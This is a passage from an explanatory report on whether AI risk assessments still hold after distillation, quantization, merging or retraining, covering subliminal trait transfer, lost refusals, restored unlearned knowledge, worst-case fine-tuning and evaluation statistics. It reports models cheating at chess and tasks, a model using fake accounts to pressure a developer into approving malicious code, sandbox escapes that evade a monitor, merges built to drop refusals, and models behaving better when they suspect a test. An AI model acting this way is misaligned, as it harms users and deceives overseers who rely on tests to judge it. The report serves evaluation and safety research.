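A student can also acquire traits that nobody could find by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. The number lists that made Qwen3-8B answer in German in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues are an example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

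Cloud and colleagues found an important condition: the trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the bases differed, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation also relies on a shared starting point. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, their outputs differ by roughly J·d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

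s = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

d · s = η · |J·d|²

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's change or not at all. This holds even if the prompts are only about numbers. A student with unrelated weights has a different J, so the argument does not apply to it. The calculation shows which way the student moves but does not guarantee that the trait will appear.

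Tang and colleagues have since shown that the effect can occur without a shared base, though it is much weaker. They trained pairs of small models and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. For pairs built on the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pre-training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

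Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues obtained it with full fine-tuning in the Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found that changing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, could hide the trait. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, so an evaluator who left out that prompt would have largely missed the trait.

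A liking for wolves is harmless, but more serious traits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested several, always with a teacher and a student from the same base:

- A teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered unrelated everyday instructions. Students trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, while students trained on the unmodified model's answers did not improve.
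- A teacher that switched to French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name wrote number sequences. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, and for none with men's names.
- A teacher that the researchers had steered to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board, also wrote number sequences. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

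The students always fell short of their teachers, and some results appeared only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the skill, but one trained on sampled text learned only the format of the answers. A model distilled through an ordinary chat interface, which returns only text, may therefore pick up fewer hidden traits than one that a developer distils from its own model.

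Distillation also passes on broad misalignment, though only in part. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned but did not reach their teachers' average rates. What the students picked up depended mostly on which model acted as the teacher, and much less on which model had written the training text. An aligned teacher could even realign a misaligned student. An assessor may therefore learn more from the teacher's identity and propensity results than from knowing that the dataset is clean.

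### The dispute over industrial-scale distillation

That information is hard to get if a developer has distilled from someone else's model without permission. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, in breach of the American developers' terms of use. The agencies called distillation a legitimate and useful technique but objected to the scale, the concealment and the copying of restricted capabilities. Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

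The two positions are compatible, since a standard technique can still be used in a way that breaks a contract. For risk assessment, a model's origins matter more than whether its training broke a contract. The agencies named R1 among the models DeepSeek trained this way. If they are right, R1's six students also derive from models that their documentation omits, and the American developers' assessments cover neither R1 nor its students.

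### Rounding the weights

Quantization raises no such questions of ancestry, and its arithmetic is simple. *QUAIL* (2026), a study of how rounding affects deliberate forgetting, describes the basic scheme. If the weights lie between w_min and w_max and each gets N bits, the step between neighbouring values is

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

and every weight w moves to the nearest step:

Q(w) = Δ × round((w − w_min) / Δ) + w_min

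Take weights that range from −0.8 to 0.8. With 4 bits, the step is 1.6 / 16 = 0.1. A weight of 0.234 lies 10.34 steps above the minimum, so it rounds to step 10 and becomes 0.2. The table shows what happens to this weight and a slightly smaller one:

| Original weight | 8 bits (step 0.00625) | 4 bits (step 0.1) | 2 bits (step 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 0.23125 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.187 | 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

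Quantizing to eight bits leaves both weights almost unchanged. At four bits they round to the same value, but at two bits they round to values that are far apart because they happen to lie on either side of a rounding boundary.

Practical formats usually divide the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and give each group its own step size. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also use sample text to find which rounding errors would change the model's outputs most. Two "4-bit versions" of the same model can therefore contain different weights.

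### Capability and refusals at lower precision

Moderate rounding reduces a model's general ability only slightly. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured how much probability quantized versions of three small chat models assigned to the original models' replies to harmless prompts. At 8 bits, the probability hardly changed. In a common 4-bit format, the typical probability per token fell by about 13% for the two Qwen models and 4% for a Llama model. This measures general language ability, not dangerous skills. Still, rounding adds no knowledge, so a finding that the original model was too weak to help with a weapon is likely to hold for its 4-bit copy, unless the original was deliberately made to forget some of what it knew.

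Refusals are less predictable. The comparison by Kadadekar, which covered six models, found the following changes, as judged by another language model:

| Format | Largest change in refusal rate for any model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 8-bit GGUF | 2.6 |
| 6-bit GGUF | 1.8 |
| 5-bit GGUF | 2.7 |
| 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 2.7 |
| 3-bit GGUF | 8.2 |
| 2-bit GGUF | 16.4 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 56.8 |
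| 4-bit GPTQ | 51.4 |

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Within this format, fewer bits generally meant larger changes. But the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions changed far more than even the 2-bit GGUF ones, so the number of bits alone was a poor guide to how much a model changed. Seven of the nine versions that lost refusals while keeping their text quality used AWQ or GPTQ.

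Kadadekar also measured truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. For every pair of quality and safety measures, better text quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. Measurements inside the models were little help, because the direction associated with refusals was almost the same in the quantized versions as in the originals, even in quantized versions that had stopped refusing.

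Other studies have found that quantization can make a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Kaya found shifts in both directions in one study. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. A 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

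Kaya then tested whether any change of this size to the weights would have had the same effect. The rounding error is the difference between the quantized weights and the original ones. Adding a shuffled copy of this error to the original weights, or random noise of the same size, shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Adding the real error with its sign flipped reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. At half the real error, Llama's general language ability was nearly intact, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

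The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which would explain why earlier studies found different effects. For example, the AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often in Kadadekar's study, while the default 4-bit version in Kaya's study was more cautious than the original, though the two studies also used different prompts. In both studies, Q4_K_M caused little or no change in refusals.

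Even harmless rounding changes individual answers. At 8 bits, only 7% to 35% of replies in Kaya's first test matched the original model's word for word, and the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so the overall rates of harmful replies stayed about the same. An evaluator who finds a few new harmful answers from a quantized model therefore can't conclude that it is less safe without comparing rates over many prompts.

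Both studies used small models, so it is unclear whether refusals in much larger ones are equally sensitive.

### Forgotten knowledge that returns

Some developers try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, and the rounding in quantization can erase such small changes.

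Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.187 to 0.194. The 4-bit scheme above rounds both values to 0.2, so the quantized weight is the same as it would be without unlearning. At 8 bits, the two values remain distinct. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of size δ, smaller than the rounding step Δ, has a 1 − δ/Δ chance of disappearing. In the 4-bit example, δ is 0.007 and Δ is 0.1, so the chance is 93%.

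*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), by Zhang and others, showed that this happens in practice. Quantizing a model could restore knowledge it had supposedly forgotten, across several quantization techniques and precision levels. The paper proposed making larger changes to selected weights during unlearning, so that the changes survive rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) also proposed taking quantization into account during unlearning.

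A quantized copy can thus be more capable than the model the evaluators tested, at least in the subject the developer tried to remove. If a risk assessment relies on unlearning, its capability results hold only at the precision tested. The developer of an open model can expect users to make 4-bit copies and can test such copies before release.

Kaya notes that attackers can also exploit rounding error, since other researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. Testing only the full-precision version of a model from an unknown source would miss the misbehavior.

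### Averaging two models

Most merging methods start from two or more fine-tuned versions of one base model and combine their differences from it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, give a general formula, which for two parents becomes:

merged = base + λ_A × (A − base) + λ_B × (B − base)

The numbers λ_A and λ_B set how much each parent contributes. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in parent A, which is good at mathematics, and 0.40 in parent B, which is good at programming. With both λ values at one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55, the average of the parents. With both at 1, it is 0.60. The same calculation applies to every weight. Some methods first discard differences from the base model that are small or that conflict between parents.

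Folding a LoRA adapter into its own parent model gives the same outputs as leaving it attached, apart from small rounding differences. The adapter already works by adding its numbers to the parent's weights, and folding does that addition in advance. Test results for the model with its adapter attached should therefore hold for the folded version.

A merge of two separately trained models may behave harmfully even if both parents passed a full assessment. Averaging the parents' weights doesn't generally average their behavior, because a neural network multiplies the effects of weights in successive layers. For example, a tiny network might have only two weights, whose product measures how readily it gives a harmful answer. If parent A has the weights 1 and 0 and parent B has 0 and 1, both score zero, but the merged model has the weights 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 0.25.

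A safeguard can disappear in the same way. Suppose the product of a model's two weights measures how strongly it refuses, and one parent's weights are 1 and 1 while the other's are −1 and −1. The product is 1 for both parents, but averaging their weights gives two zeros, so the merged model doesn't refuse. Fine-tuned versions of one base model usually have weights much closer together than this, which is probably why so many merges work. Such failures are less likely when the weights are close, but they are still possible.

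This failure can be caused deliberately in real models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes parent models that each refused harmful requests but produced a merged model that complied. This result does not show how often ordinary merges go wrong.

### One unsafe parent, and one weak base

The more familiar problem is a parent model that was already unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 ("One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch") that common merging methods can pass on a parent's misalignment along with its skills. They addressed this by including safety data when choosing how to combine the models. They measured safety by classifying answers to a fixed set of prompts.

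Ma and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 120 merged models. They combined each of three chat models with either a mathematics specialist or an "uncensored" version that refused few requests, using four methods and five values of λ. Merging with the uncensored version raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 20% to as much as 61% for a Qwen model, and from 17% to 54% for a Llama model. The choice of merging method made almost no difference.

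Most of the apparent safety gain from the mathematics specialist in Qwen and Llama was an artefact of how the automated judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral's refusals were weak to begin with, and merging it with either version increased the harm from 48% to between 51% and 65%. Whether an added skill makes a model more harmful can therefore depend on the model.

Ma and colleagues then attacked some of the merged models with a program that searches for wording that bypasses refusals. The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama had both looked safe under the fixed prompts, but the program raised attack success rates to between 28% and 38% for Qwen, while they stayed at or below 12% for Llama. With publicly known jailbreak templates, the rates rose to between 66% and 76% for Qwen and between 22% and 24% for Llama.

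The attack also succeeded 48% of the time against the unmerged Qwen model, so merging did not cause the weakness. Inferring from the results on the fixed prompts that the merged model was robust would have been a mistake. Re-tests of a merged model should use attacks at least as strong as those in the original assessment.

Merging a chat model with its base model affects refusals more than capability. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level as the base model's share of the merge grew. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, at 60% to 62% for a Qwen model. These results are consistent with post-training mostly changing which abilities a model displays. The paper also argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Its measurements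 fit that claim, but averaging weights does not guarantee it, as the two-weight example shows.

Merging can also make a model safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues made specialist models safer, while keeping them useful, by merging in the weight changes from safety training. *SafeMERGE* does this only for layers that fine-tuning has moved away from safe behaviour. But subtracting the same weight changes can remove safety training, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

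### Lineage, compute and exposed claims

The three kinds of modification leave an assessor with different records to look for and different claims to doubt:

| Modification | Where the weights come from | New compute | Claims most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a new network | Nowhere: training starts from random weights | A full training run | All of them, since no earlier assessment covers any of the weights |
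| Distillation into an existing model | The starting model; the teacher supplies only outputs | Usually a small share of the original training | Capabilities that the teacher demonstrates, refusals, and propensities if the two share a base |
| Quantization | One model, with its weights rounded | Almost none | Refusals, and capability limits that depend on unlearning |
| Merging | Two or more models | Almost none | Refusals and resistance to attack, and capabilities that combine the parents' skills |

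A model's weights can help to show which model it was derived from, but they do not directly identify the teacher of a distilled model. For distilled models, the assessor therefore depends more on what the developer discloses. For merged models, the assessor needs to know both the parent models and the proportions in which they were combined.

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to which claims about the original no longer hold. If R1's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a student model on them once would process 4 billion tokens and use a thousandth of the compute needed to pre-train that student on 4 trillion. That would be enough to turn an ordinary model into a strong mathematical reasoner. Conversely, a merge that takes minutes on a laptop can have a very large compute total under the European Commission's count, which includes the compute used to produce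 every parent model.

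## How an assessment can be shown to carry over

Compute totals and dataset screens are poor guides to what a modification has changed, so a developer who wants to keep relying on an earlier assessment needs better evidence. The developer can build the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make and show that even that version's risk is acceptable. It can also run the same tests on the original and the modified model. Or it can agree with a regulator in advance which changes will not need a new assessment.

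### Bounding the most dangerous version

Suppose a developer wants one assessment to cover every version that others could make for up to $5 million. It spends that much on worst-case fine-tuning, making its own model as dangerous as possible, and tests the result. If it does this well, then

risk of any version within the budget ≤ risk of the worst-case version < acceptable limit

The hospital's fine-tuned model and the hobbyist's 4-bit file then need no tests of their own, because the developer has already tested something worse. The argument has four premises:

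- The developer came close to the most dangerous version that the budget allows.
- No real modifier will have more to work with, for as long as the model circulates.
- The tests capture the abilities that matter for the risk.
- The risk depends on what the model can do, and not on its refusals or tendencies.

OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker who has strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker by applying OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

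They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught it to search the web while working through public and internal datasets. Early experiments had shown that it lagged furthest behind experts in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They therefore used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to plant errors in existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

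The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and, with web browsing, roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model.

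Training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated networks that required a longer chain of steps, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

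OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the weights.

### Where the bound is weak

The first premise has some support. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. In biology, taking a majority vote among several answers did not help. Because these quite different methods all reached about the same level, an obvious improvement is less likely to remain.

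Wallace and colleagues list several things that could still have raised the scores, including larger datasets, better software around the model and more pre-training on biology. They had cut some of the biology text in pre-training by about half, and a comparison with a similar OpenAI model suggested that this made little difference. That is indirect evidence about how much an attacker could gain by putting the text back.

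The choice of comparison models matters too. Wallace and colleagues did not apply worst-case fine-tuning to the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. Comparisons with existing models can also understate the risk from a series of releases. If ten models in turn each exceed the best existing open model by two points, the last one is 20 points above the starting level, though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

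The bound also goes out of date. If the cost of a given improvement halves each year, $5 million in 2028 will buy what cost $40 million in 2025. A dollar limit also doesn't account for the quality of the teacher model. The solutions used in the gpt-oss experiment came from a precursor to o3, but a modifier can now train the same weights on answers from much more capable models. DeepSeek's students improved greatly through this kind of training, so the failure of one older teacher is little evidence that a newer one would fail. An assessment that relies on a bound can therefore stop being valid even if nobody has modified the model. The developer can repeat the exercise when methods improve, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so it needs to leave a margin before release, similar to the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed.

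The bound does not carry over propensity results. A developer could train a model to lie as often as possible but would learn little, because almost any model can be trained to lie nearly all the time. The worst propensity that training can produce is usually too bad to be a useful limit. A capability bound helps only indirectly, by showing that the model is too weak to do serious damage even if it tries.

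Refusals are simpler to handle because worst-case fine-tuning removes them, so a verdict that still holds afterward does not depend on them. This makes bounding a natural choice for open-weight models. A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own service can test with much less training, since it can limit how much users do.

Later guidance supports the method but does not settle how to do it well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release, and adds pruning, quantization, distillation and merging to the list of possible attacks. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have required developers' testing to address later modifications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls malicious fine-tuning essential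 to worst-case assessment, but adds that researchers still do not know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. It cites findings that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, far fewer than a multimillion-dollar budget would pay for. Few other developers seem to have publicly repeated OpenAI's exercise.

For closed models, developers more often report parts of the method. A Future of Life Institute comparison found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested versions trained to help without refusing, and that Google DeepMind had reported repeated attempts and extra tools. It found no mention of comparable methods for at least four of the other five developers it examined. Without such methods, a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard.

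### Comparing two versions

A developer that updates its own model may use far more training than any outside attacker could afford, and it usually cares about propensities as well as capabilities. The natural approach is to rerun the original tests on the new version and compare the results. The EU Code of Practice relies on this kind of comparison for its "similarly safe or safer" models.

To carry an old assessment over to a modified model, the developer should choose the largest rise in score it would tolerate and show that the data rule out anything larger. The usual statistical test, which checks whether two scores differ by more than chance would explain, is unsuitable because a developer could pass it by asking few questions. With very few questions, the test will rarely find a significant difference, even if the model has changed a lot.

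Take a test of dangerous knowledge on which the original model scores 60%, and suppose the developer wants to rule out a rise of more than 3 percentage points. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a version that has risen by exactly 3 points. It also wants an 80% chance of clearing a version that has not changed. If each model answers its own independent set of questions, each set needs about

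n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 3,300

questions. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The product 0.6 × 0.4 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, doubled because there are two models.

Asking both models the same questions is much more efficient. Some questions are easy for both versions and some are hard for both, and these say nothing about a change. Only the "flips" matter, the questions that exactly one version gets right. If f is the share of flips, the formula becomes

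n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / 0.03²

| Share of questions that flip | Questions needed to rule out a 3-point rise |
|---|---|
| 5% | 340 |
| 10% | 690 |
| 20% | 1,370 |
| 48% | 3,300 |

The last row shows the share of flips expected if the two models' answers were independent, and it gives the same number as separate sets of questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical share at around 10% for models optimised by methods such as quantization. The share may be much higher for a heavily retrained model.

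Pairing requires the original model's result on each question. A downstream modifier who has only a published overall score, such as 60%, has to run the original model again. They can do this if the weights are open and the questions are available, but developers often have good reasons to keep questions about weapons secret.

The two ways of testing can lead to different decisions. Suppose both versions answer the same 700 questions and 70 answers flip, 42 from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, raising the score by 2 points. Kübler and colleagues recommend treating each flip as a coin toss. A fair coin would give at least 42 heads in 70 tosses about 6% of the time, so the rise is not significant at the conventional 5% level. Yet the data are compatible with a true rise of up to about 4 points, so the developer has not ruled out a rise of 3 points. If the flips had split 36 to 34,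 the upper limit would have been about 2.3 points, and the developer could have kept the old result.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often too small to rule out a small rise in capability. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI compared models and human experts on 52 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Even if the original and modified models answered the same 52 questions, and only 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the test could reliably rule out only a rise of roughly 11 points or more. Adding questions about the same protocols would help less than their number suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. With a standard error three times as large, a test needs nine times as many questions for the same precision.

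An easier improvement is to ask each question several times, since a model's answers vary between attempts. Miller shows that four answers per question can halve the variance if the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even make the comparison noisier.

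Some flips occur without any modification. Kübler and colleagues explain that the same weights can give different answers on different hardware, or when the computer processes a request alongside different ones. They cite measurements in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% for such reasons. Comparing the original model with itself, on the equipment planned for the new version, shows how much of the difference between the two versions is noise.

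They also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. This makes sense for checking whether quantization has damaged a model. It could be a mistake when testing for new dangerous abilities, because a real gain would show up on the questions that the original model always fails.

### Rare acts and many tests

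For rare but serious behaviour, the number of trials matters more than the comparison. Suppose an agent commits no bad acts in 300 trials. If its true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 10,000 bad acts in a million similar tasks.

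Finding no misbehavior in either version does not show that the rate has stayed the same. An update could raise it from zero to 0.5%, and a developer running 300 trials would miss the change 22% of the time. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without misbehavior. A developer can make better use of a limited number of trials by concentrating on situations where the model is more likely to misbehave, but the resulting rate applies to those situations and not to ordinary use.

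Running many benchmarks also makes false alarms likely. If an identical copy of a model is tested on 20 noisy, independent benchmarks, chance alone will make it score higher than the original on each one about half the time. The probability that it scores higher on none of them is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million, so a rule that requires a new assessment whenever any dangerous-capability score rises would require one for practically every copy. Counting only rises that are significant at the 5% level helps, but 64% of identical copies would still need a new assessment.

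Ruling out a 3-point rise on every benchmark is harder still. If an unchanged model had an 80% chance of success on each of 20 benchmarks, it would clear all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising this to about 82% requires a 99% chance on each benchmark. If 10% of answers flip, that takes about 1,750 paired questions per benchmark instead of 690.

A developer can decide which tests will be decisive, and how large a rise it will tolerate, before it sees any scores. This guards against running every test and then emphasising the favourable results. If the other benchmarks show warning signs, the developer can follow up with new questions.

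### When a model recognises the test

More test questions do not help if the two versions respond differently to being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported on its testing of new models before release. Its post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

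Considering the possibility does not prove that the model behaved differently because of it. But a simple calculation shows how much it could distort a comparison. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 2% of runs that they take for a test and in 20% of the others. The old version suspects a test in 30% of runs and the new one in 96%:

old version: 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 20% = 14.6%

new version: 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

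The new version looks more than five times better behaved, but the two versions act identically whenever they hold the same belief about whether they are being tested. In real use, where neither has much reason to suspect a test, they would behave equally badly.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on this effect. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable were given a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line about a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer version therefore cheated less than the older one by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. These figures don't show how large the gap would be in real work, since Fable 5.2 may well have suspected a test even without the line. The author calls the work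 tentative, and the result comes from a single artificial task.

Anthropic has tried to measure test recognition from its models' internal activity. Investigators with tools for reading this activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changed the models' behaviour. A comparison needs that estimate, because a model that becomes more careful under test and one that plays along because it thinks nothing is real could both produce the 43% figure.

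In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being evaluated. Running more of the same tests would not settle the disagreement.

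A fairer comparison would run both versions with and without clues that they are being tested, and report the results separately. Realistic tasks, perhaps based on records of actual use, should also narrow the gap in how often the two versions recognise a test. Neither method guarantees an answer, and Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, expects more capable models to become better at hiding their awareness. If the new version is much more aware than the old one, a better score is weak evidence of better behaviour. A worse score is more informative, since a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test will probably also misbehave when it doesn't.

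Refusals can distort comparisons as well. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what an agent can do), 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that was shown only its actions. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. However, Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, and the calculation excluded those. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that always tried and succeeded 14% of the time would look much safer if refusals were excluded, but almost the same if they were included. The 45% is the right figure for a claim about capability, because someone could fine-tune away the refusals, but the total should include refusals when the claim is about how the model tends to act.

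### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators have another way to avoid a full assessment for every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

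According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a particular eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new cameras if the updated version still finds at least 90% of cases and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy eyes in a fixed set of test images. The FDA has approved this method of checking, but the company still has to test every update and keep the old version if an update misses either target. If it wants the software to detect a second disease, it has to go back to the FDA.

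The EU AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system has reached the market or entered use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. To count, the change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

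Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For instance, a provider could document that its recruitment software will adjust to new job titles every month, and set limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. Using the same software to decide whom to dismiss would be a change of purpose, which a documented learning process for ranking applicants would not cover.

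Such arrangements depend on knowing what the product is for. The eye-disease software gives one kind of answer about one kind of image, and doctors can determine whether the answer is right. A few thousand test images can represent most of the images it will be given. The company also controls which version its customers use, so it can stop an update that fails.

A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Developers often train a new version to gain abilities the old one lacked, and they may not know which ones will emerge. Training can also have side effects far from its purpose, such as emergent misalignment, that a plan may not test for. Even a well-written plan binds only the developer that agreed to it, not downstream modifiers.

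Agreements in advance are more promising for a few narrow changes to general models. Before converting a model to 8-bit, a developer could specify the exact format, choose the test questions, and state how much the model's refusal rate and its scores on dangerous knowledge may change. It could do much the same for a change of hardware. For another round of reinforcement learning, it could also set tests and limits in advance, but it would need to look for changes it had not anticipated.

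## The EU's one-third-of-compute criterion for modifiers

Tests can show how much a modified model differs from the original, and the EU's AI Act makes the model's provider responsible for running them. The European Commission determines who counts as the provider of the modified version mainly by comparing amounts of training compute.

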